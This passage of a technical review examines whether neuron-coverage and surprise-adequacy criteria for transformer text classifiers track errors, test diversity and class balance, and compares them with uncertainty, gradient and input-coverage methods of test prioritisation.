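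An earlier layer may reveal unusual words or spelling before the model reduces the text to a label. The start marker is a poor choice there because few layers have added information from the words to it. Averages over word positions are more useful, but they usually vary more for short texts. Short texts would therefore look more surprising, and a suite of them would have a higher NLC.

Storage also limits how many units MDSA can cover together. For a classifier with two labels, MDSA on one 768-coordinate layer needs about 1.2 million covariance values. Joining all 64,512 units that Ren and colleagues count would require 8.3 billion, or 33 gigabytes at four bytes each. DSA needs no covariance matrix, but it compares each test with the stored training outputs. On 10,000 small images, surprise coverage took 433 seconds with DSA and 14 seconds with MDSA, while NLC took 4 seconds.

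It would be reasonable to calculate MDSA separately for the start marker in layer 12 and for the word average in a middle layer, comparing each test text with training texts of similar length. If a text is surprising only in the middle layer, its wording is probably unusual, but its layer 12 output is still close to those of training examples with the predicted label. Someone should check that label by hand, because a confident mistake can have the same low score in layer 12 as a correct prediction.

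## Do the criteria track errors and diversity, and do they guide test generation?

A coverage score is worth calculating if it rises when a test suite contains more errors or more variety, or if it helps a program find new errors. Ren and colleagues tested all three possibilities on six transformers: the encoders BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, the decoders GPT-2 and LLaMA, and the encoder-decoder T5. They trained the models on four classification tasks, such as judging film reviews and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. LLaMA and T5 also translated and summarized texts.

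They calculated seven criteria in 11 settings: NC at thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75; KMNC with k = 10, 50 and 100; and NBC, SNAC, NLC, NLC+ and CC in one setting each. To reduce the effect of chance, they trained each model with five random seeds and averaged the results.

### Errors and harmless edits

The error experiment starts with 5,000 test texts that the model classifies correctly, split equally among the labels. Attack programs then alter each text until the model misclassifies it. DeepWordBug changes characters, TextFooler replaces words, and TextBugger does both. Adding 5,000 altered texts doubles the suite, so coverage could rise because the new texts cause errors or simply because they are new. Ma and colleagues did not determine which explanation was correct in their early experiment on images.

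To separate the two explanations, Ren and colleagues made another 5,000 texts with similar edits that don't change the prediction. In one of their examples, the model still labels a pair of questions correctly when "How" becomes "Htow", but not when "medicine" becomes "medicwne". The next table shows how much each set added to the coverage of the original texts, averaged over the encoders.

| Criterion | Change from harmless edits | Change from attacks | p-value |
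|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.25 | 0.000 | 0.000 | – |
| NC, threshold 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.000 | – |
| NC, threshold 0.75 | +0.024 | +0.026 | 0.006 |
| KMNC, k = 10 | +0.002 | +0.002 | – |
| KMNC, k = 50 | +0.018 | +0.018 | 0.187 |
| KMNC, k = 100 | +0.028 | +0.029 | 0.031 |
| NBC | +0.193 | +0.198 | 0.007 |
| SNAC | +0.194 | +0.201 | 0.003 |
| NLC | −0.007 | −0.013 | 0.315 |
| NLC+ | +0.016 | +0.014 | 0.588 |
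| CC | +0.007 | +0.010 | 0.008 |

NC can barely rise at the lower thresholds because BERT's 5,000 original texts already score 1.000 at a threshold of 0.25 and 0.999 at 0.5. Where coverage does rise, harmless edits account for nearly all of the increase, including 19.3 of the 19.8 percentage points for NBC.

In Ren and colleagues' study, the average extra gain from errors over all three kinds of model is tiny, although the figures for it disagree. The abstract gives 0.32 points and the results section 0.28, but the 33 pairs of values in the table give 0.23. The 11 pairs for encoders give only 0.09.

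Some of these differences are still statistically significant. The p-values come from paired t-tests on five subsamples, and the p-value of 0.007 for NBC indicates that attacks quite consistently raised it more than harmless edits did, but not that the difference is large enough to use. On BERT, adding TextBugger's texts brings NBC to 0.704, while adding TextFooler's brings it to 0.657. The choice of attack therefore affects NBC about nine times as much as whether the edits change the prediction. A tester who saw NBC rise by 0.2 could not tell from this whether the new texts had fooled the model.

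The p-values may also be less reliable than they look, since the five subsamples aren't independent if they share texts. One p-value for T5 also conflicts with the averages. Harmless edits raised NBC by 0.208 and attacks raised it by 0.199, but the one-sided test for a larger rise from attacks has a p-value of 0.064. That value should be above 0.5, because attacks raised NBC less on average.

### Were the edits equally heavy?

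Ren and colleagues matched harmless edits to attacks by type (character or word), but they don't report how many words the harmless edits and the attacks changed. An attack keeps editing a text until the label flips, so it may change several words where a harmless edit changes one. Some of the small gain credited to errors could then come from changing more words. If the harmless edits changed more words instead, the effect of errors would be larger than the table shows.

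The attacks could provide a closer control. They usually change one word at a time, so the text just before the label flips differs from the adversarial text by a single edit. Comparing coverage on those two texts would isolate the error much better.

The high starting value of NBC raises another doubt. BERT's original texts score 0.496, which means that ordinary, correctly classified texts push neurons past about half of all their range limits. Suppose a neuron's range comes from N training texts and the suite has M texts of the same kind. Each of the N + M texts is equally likely to have the highest value, so the chance that the suite exceeds the upper limit is:

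M / (N + M)

The smallest of the four training sets for classification has 25,000 texts, so with 5,000 tests the formula gives at most 5,000/30,000, or 17%. We would expect a value near 50% if the ranges came from only 5,000 texts. This is plausible, because Ren and colleagues mention samples of 1,000 and 5,000 when they discuss suite sizes and the data needed to set the ranges.

When the ranges come from 5,000 texts, adding another 5,000 unedited texts would raise the expected score from 50% to 10,000/15,000, or 67%. That is a gain of 16.7 points, compared with 19.3 points from harmless edits. The comparison is rough because edited copies resemble their originals, but it suggests that doubling the suite explains most of the rise. A control set of 5,000 unedited texts would have shown this directly.

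### Varied texts and copies of a few texts

Coverage does much better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with a narrow suite of the same size, which they made by repeatedly editing a small number of those texts. They also made a larger narrow suite by adding more edited copies. They describe the starting set as 10% of the originals, which would be 500 texts, but later give its size as 100.

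For BERT, some of the scores were:

| Criterion | Original texts | Larger narrow suite | Narrow suite of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 0.830 | 0.746 | 0.657 |
| KMNC, k = 100 | 0.930 | 0.900 | 0.859 |
| NBC | 0.496 | 0.422 | 0.323 |
| NLC | 0.193 | 0.087 | 0.079 |
| NLC+ | 0.672 | 0.643 | 0.644 |
| CC | 0.027 | 0.016 | 0.014 |

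They expected the original texts to score highest and the narrow suite of equal size to score lowest. Using BERT, LLaMA and T5, they count 26 successes in 33 classification settings, including 8 of 11 for BERT. One of the 26 is a mistake, because the larger narrow suite scores 0.481 on NLC+ with T5, above the original texts at 0.479. They also count 18 successes in 22 translation and summarization settings. The total is 44 of 55, although they write "44 out of 56".

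Part of this expected order has little to do with variety, because the larger narrow suite has more texts, and adding texts to a suite can never lower NC, KMNC, NBC or SNAC. Comparing the original texts with both narrow suites is more informative. The original texts score higher than both in 29 of the 33 classification settings, and three of the four exceptions are ties at low NC thresholds.

NLC also looks better by this measure than its one success in three suggests, since adding copies of the same few texts needn't increase their spread. NLC ranks the original texts first on all three models, and on BERT they score 2.4 times as high as the narrow suite of equal size.

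This is the best evidence so far that coverage measures something useful in a transformer. But the contrast is extreme, and few testers would need coverage to tell copies of 100 texts from 5,000 different ones. Ren and colleagues also kept the suite size fixed while varying the number of starting texts, and coverage generally rose with that number. They didn't compare coverage with simpler measures, such as the number of distinct words, which might rank the suites just as well without access to the model.

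### Balance between labels

A similar experiment varied class balance. One suite had 2,500 texts with a single label, another had 5,000 with that label, and the third had 2,500 texts for each of two labels. Ren and colleagues expected coverage to rise in that order, and it did in 30 of 33 settings. For BERT, it did in 9 of 11 settings, with ties at the two lower NC thresholds.

On BERT, adding a second label raised NBC and NC more than doubling the number of texts did. Doubling a single-label suite to 5,000 texts raised NBC from 0.399 to 0.420, and replacing half of those texts with texts of another label raised it to 0.496. NC at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 0.590 to 0.675 and then to 0.830.

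However, a tester doesn't need coverage to measure class balance. The model classifies every text in these suites correctly, so counting the predicted labels would give the exact balance with almost no extra work. It would be more useful to know whether coverage detects a lack of variety within one label that a label count would miss, such as when none of the positive reviews contain negation.

At least one of the BERT scores must also be wrong. For the suite of 2,500 texts, KMNC is 0.751 with k = 50 and 0.775 with k = 100. Doubling k cuts each section in half. Every covered half lies inside a section that already counted as covered, so the share of sections covered can't rise. Correcting the error would probably not change the order of the suites, but the raw results need checking before anyone relies on small differences.

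### Coverage as a guide to new errors

For test generation, Ren and colleagues made 10,000 altered versions of 1,000 test texts, using synonyms, changes of tense and repetition. With coverage guidance, they queued any altered text that raised coverage for further changes. They counted an altered text as adversarial if it changed the prediction.

| Guidance | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 | Running time |
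|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 (15.89%) | Not given |
| NC | 1,604 (16.04%) | 97 seconds |
| NBC | 1,815 (18.15%) | 115 seconds |
| SNAC | 1,801 (18.01%) | 157 seconds |
| A rise in any of the three | 2,045 (20.45%) | 265 seconds |

The 15 extra texts from NC could easily be due to chance. Even if all the texts were independent, the standard error of the difference between two of these percentages would be about 0.5 points. NBC and SNAC did better, and combining the three criteria beat random mutation by 4.56 points, which is 29% more adversarial texts. The abstract also gives 4.56, but the introduction gives 3.35.

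The combination's gain of 4.56 points is hard to explain. Any rise in SNAC also raises NBC, so at least one of the three criteria rises exactly when NC or NBC does. Yet guidance by NC alone gained 0.15 points and by NBC alone 2.26, which together make only about half of the combination's gain. Each strategy has a single reported count, so readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from chance.

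Repeated editing may explain part of the gain. Random mutation seems to start from the original texts every time, whereas coverage guidance returns some altered texts to the queue, where they can accumulate edits. Texts with more edits are probably more likely to change the prediction, whatever their coverage. This would also fit the weak result for NC, since a nearly saturated criterion returns few texts to the queue. A fairer control would return the same number of randomly chosen altered texts.

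Several successive edits can also change a text's meaning, so the new prediction may be correct. One fragile text can produce many changed predictions, so the 2,045 changes counted may reflect fewer distinct faults.

The strategies had the same number of texts, but not necessarily the same time. At its rate of 15.89%, random mutation would need about 12,870 texts to find 2,045 adversarial ones, which is 2,870 more texts than it had. No time is given for random mutation, which suggests that the 265 seconds is the time that coverage added. If so, random mutation would have to process only 11 texts per second to get through the extra 2,870 in that time. BERT can classify short texts far faster than that on the type of GPU in this experiment, so random mutation might find more adversarial texts if both strategies had equal time.

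For translation and summarization, Ren and colleagues found that BLEU, a score for how closely an output matches a reference text, fell by 7.11% with random mutation and by 10.65% with all three criteria, but using all three took about 7,700 seconds. The extra time is much harder to justify for these tasks.

### Uncertainty scores

The easiest way to look for a classifier's errors is to start with the texts on which it is least certain, since it already gives a probability for each label. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, compared this approach with neuron coverage and surprise adequacy on three image datasets and one of film reviews, training 100 models for each. The film-review models were transformers.

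They therefore tested traditional neuron coverage (NC, KMNC, NBC and SNAC) on a text transformer four years before the study that Ren and colleagues call the first.

Weiss and Tonella scored each ordering of the tests by the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). If m of n tests fail and F_i is the position of the i-th failing test, then:

APFD = 1 − (F₁ + … + F_m) / (n · m) + 1 / (2n)

For example, if the first and third of ten tests fail, APFD is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 85%. Random order gives 50% on average. The next table shows the results for the review classifier, including those on a larger test set with typing errors, wrong autocorrections and poorly chosen synonyms.

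| Signal | Original reviews | With corrupted reviews | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty from label probabilities | 73.5% | 68.9% | 3 seconds |
| Surprise adequacy, DSA | 66.2% | 65.2% | 43 seconds |
| Surprise adequacy, MDSA | 65.8% | 64.1% | 3 seconds |
| NBC | 60.1% | 54.0% | 34 seconds |
| KMNC, k = 2 | 51.4% | 50.1% | 33 seconds |
| SNAC | 51.3% | 50.0% | 34 seconds |
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 26.5% | 30.8% | 19 seconds |

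Four different uncertainty scores gave exactly the same result. This is because the task has only two labels. If the more likely label has probability p, the simplest score is 1 − p, while DeepGini gives:

1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

Both fall as p rises from 0.5 to 1, so they rank the texts the same way. A tester with a positive-or-negative classifier can use 1 − p alone.

NC did far worse than random order because misclassified reviews tended to have lower coverage than correctly classified ones. Reversing an ordering changes its APFD to 100% minus the original value, so starting with the lowest coverage would have scored 73.5%, almost the same as uncertainty. NC in this model may largely reflect confidence, with stronger activations on easy reviews than on unclear ones. NC at this threshold also scored below 50% on all three image datasets.

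In this comparison, Weiss and Tonella used only two sections per neuron for KMNC because the larger values in the study they were replicating took too long. More sections might have given KMNC a better result, but would have taken longer to compute.

Ranking inputs by uncertainty puts confidently wrong predictions late in the order, and these predictions can also get low surprise scores. Weiss and Tonella warn against evaluating uncertainty on adversarial samples, because many attacks stop as soon as the prediction changes, which leaves the model's confidence low. DeepGini scored above 98% on adversarial digits in an earlier study, but 87.8% on corrupted digits in Weiss and Tonella's study. The attacks that Ren and colleagues used would probably favour uncertainty in the same way.

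Surprise adequacy clearly outperformed DeepGini on corrupted reviews when used to choose new training data rather than to find errors. Internal activity can therefore contain useful information that is missing from the label probabilities, but there is no sign that the neuron-by-neuron criteria captured it.

### Encoders for code and for images

Testers of code classifiers face a similar choice, since an expert may have to check each prediction by hand. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) covers 17 trained models for code, including 10 encoders such as CodeBERT and UniXcoder. The models detected duplicated functions, security weaknesses or signs of poor maintenance. The researchers used uncertainty or surprise adequacy to select 200 inputs for checking, and repeated each selection 30 times.

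Uncertainty was effective at finding failures early, while surprise adequacy was more dependable for estimating a model's overall accuracy. The estimate needs a correction when a method deliberately picks risky inputs. Let N be the number of available inputs, π_i the chance of selecting input i, and y_i = 1 if the model fails on it and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate is:

(1/N) · Σ y_i / π_i, summed over the selected inputs

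Each failure is weighted by the inverse of its input's selection probability, so a failing input with a 20% chance of selection counts as five failures. Raw neuron coverage can't provide a similar estimate of accuracy, because a coverage of 80% has no known relation to accuracy.

The results varied greatly between models and tasks, and some of the models were weak. When looking for security weaknesses, ModernBERT was right on only 46% of the code samples, which is worse than a coin toss, and such a model's confidence is unlikely to be a good guide to its errors. *On-the-Fly Input Adaptation for Reliable Code Intelligence* (2026) reports poor results for uncertainty on two larger code models, DeepSeek-Coder-7B and CodeLlama-7B. A wrong prediction had a higher uncertainty score than a correct one with a probability of only 0.50 to 0.66, where 0.50 is chance. Both models are decoders, so this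 doesn't directly contradict the results for encoders, but it shows that testers should check uncertainty on a labelled sample before relying on it.

Asgari and colleagues did not test neuron coverage. They also left out attention-head measures because these require choosing layers and heads and deciding how to combine them, and no single choice suits both encoders and decoders.

No published work appears to measure neuron coverage on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process these much as BERT processes tokens. These models would make a good test case because they usually receive the same number of patches for every image, so differences in length would not distort averages or maxima over positions. If coverage still failed to separate errors from harmless changes, input length could not be the reason.

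### Gradients and attention in question answering

Testers can also use signals from inside a model other than activation counts. *Improving QA System Testing Efficiency Through White-Box Test Prioritization* (Shao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) orders tests for a question-answering model based on T5. Each test inserts a sentence into the question or the accompanying text, and the answer should stay the same.

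Their gradient method measures how strongly each word of the original question affects the model's loss. It then ranks tests by the largest gradient among the most important question words that also appear in the inserted sentence. If none appear, the test scores zero. Their attention method estimates how closely the inserted sentence relates to the answer by combining attention weights between input and output with a word alignment from BERT.

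They measured the area under the curve of faults found as testing progressed, where a higher value means that faults appear earlier:

| Dataset | Original order | Gradient order | Ideal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 51.37 | 58.24 | 89.72 |
| NarrativeQA | 51.04 | 55.54 | 84.59 |
| SQuAD2 | 50.19 | 52.68 | 80.86 |

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the first 1,000 tests revealed 315 faults in gradient order, compared with 221 in the original order. This gain is worthwhile but closes only 18% of the gap between the original order and the ideal one. On SQuAD2, gradient order closes 8% of the gap. Attention order did about as well as the original order overall. On SQuAD2, it did about 5% better, close to the relative gain from gradient order.

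Much simpler signals might explain some of the advantage. The gradient method favours inserted sentences that repeat words from the question, but the experiment did not test a ranking by shared words alone. Shao and colleagues also found more faults when the inserted sentence was long relative to the question, so ranking by relative length would be another simple baseline. They did not compare either method with neuron coverage or uncertainty.

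### Coverage of the input instead of the model

A tester can also define coverage units in the text itself. Karbasizadeh, Faghih and Golshanrad (2024), in *Effective Black Box Testing of Sentiment Analysis Classification Networks*, did this for a transformer that classifies the emotion in tweets. They labelled the emotion of verbs, adjectives, adverbs and nouns, and counted the combinations that occurred in the test suite. For example, a sentence with a sad verb and a joyful adverb covers one combination.

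With n kinds of word and α possible emotions for each, coverage for groups of k kinds is:

number of combinations found / (C(n, k) · α^k)

With four kinds of word, six emotions and k = 2, there are C(4, 2) × 6² = 216 combinations, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k kinds from n. Karbasizadeh and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus, a language model, to write sentences for missing combinations. Coverage rose by an average of 14 points for k = 2 and 18 for k = 3. The classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the original tests to 88% for k = 2 and 85% for k = 3.

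The total of 216 pairs may be too high. Under the paper's definitions, nouns have six possible values, including neutral, and the other three kinds of word have five. That makes 3 × 25 + 3 × 30 = 165 possible pairs, so the score could not exceed 76%. Pair coverage started at 62% and rose by 14 points, so the new sentences may have reached every possible pair on average, even though the score seems to leave a quarter of the pairs untested.

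The fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret. A sentence written to mix sadness and joy may have no single correct label, and the labels came from a weighted vote of six other classifiers instead of people. Karbasizadeh and colleagues have no control set of sentences that the same language model wrote without aiming for missing combinations. The classifier might do worse on any generated sentences because they don't resemble tweets.

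Even so, input coverage has a practical advantage over neuron coverage. If no test sentence combines a sad verb with a joyful adverb, the tester knows to write one that does. The tester can't work out what kind of sentence to write just from knowing that a hidden unit in layer 7 is uncovered.
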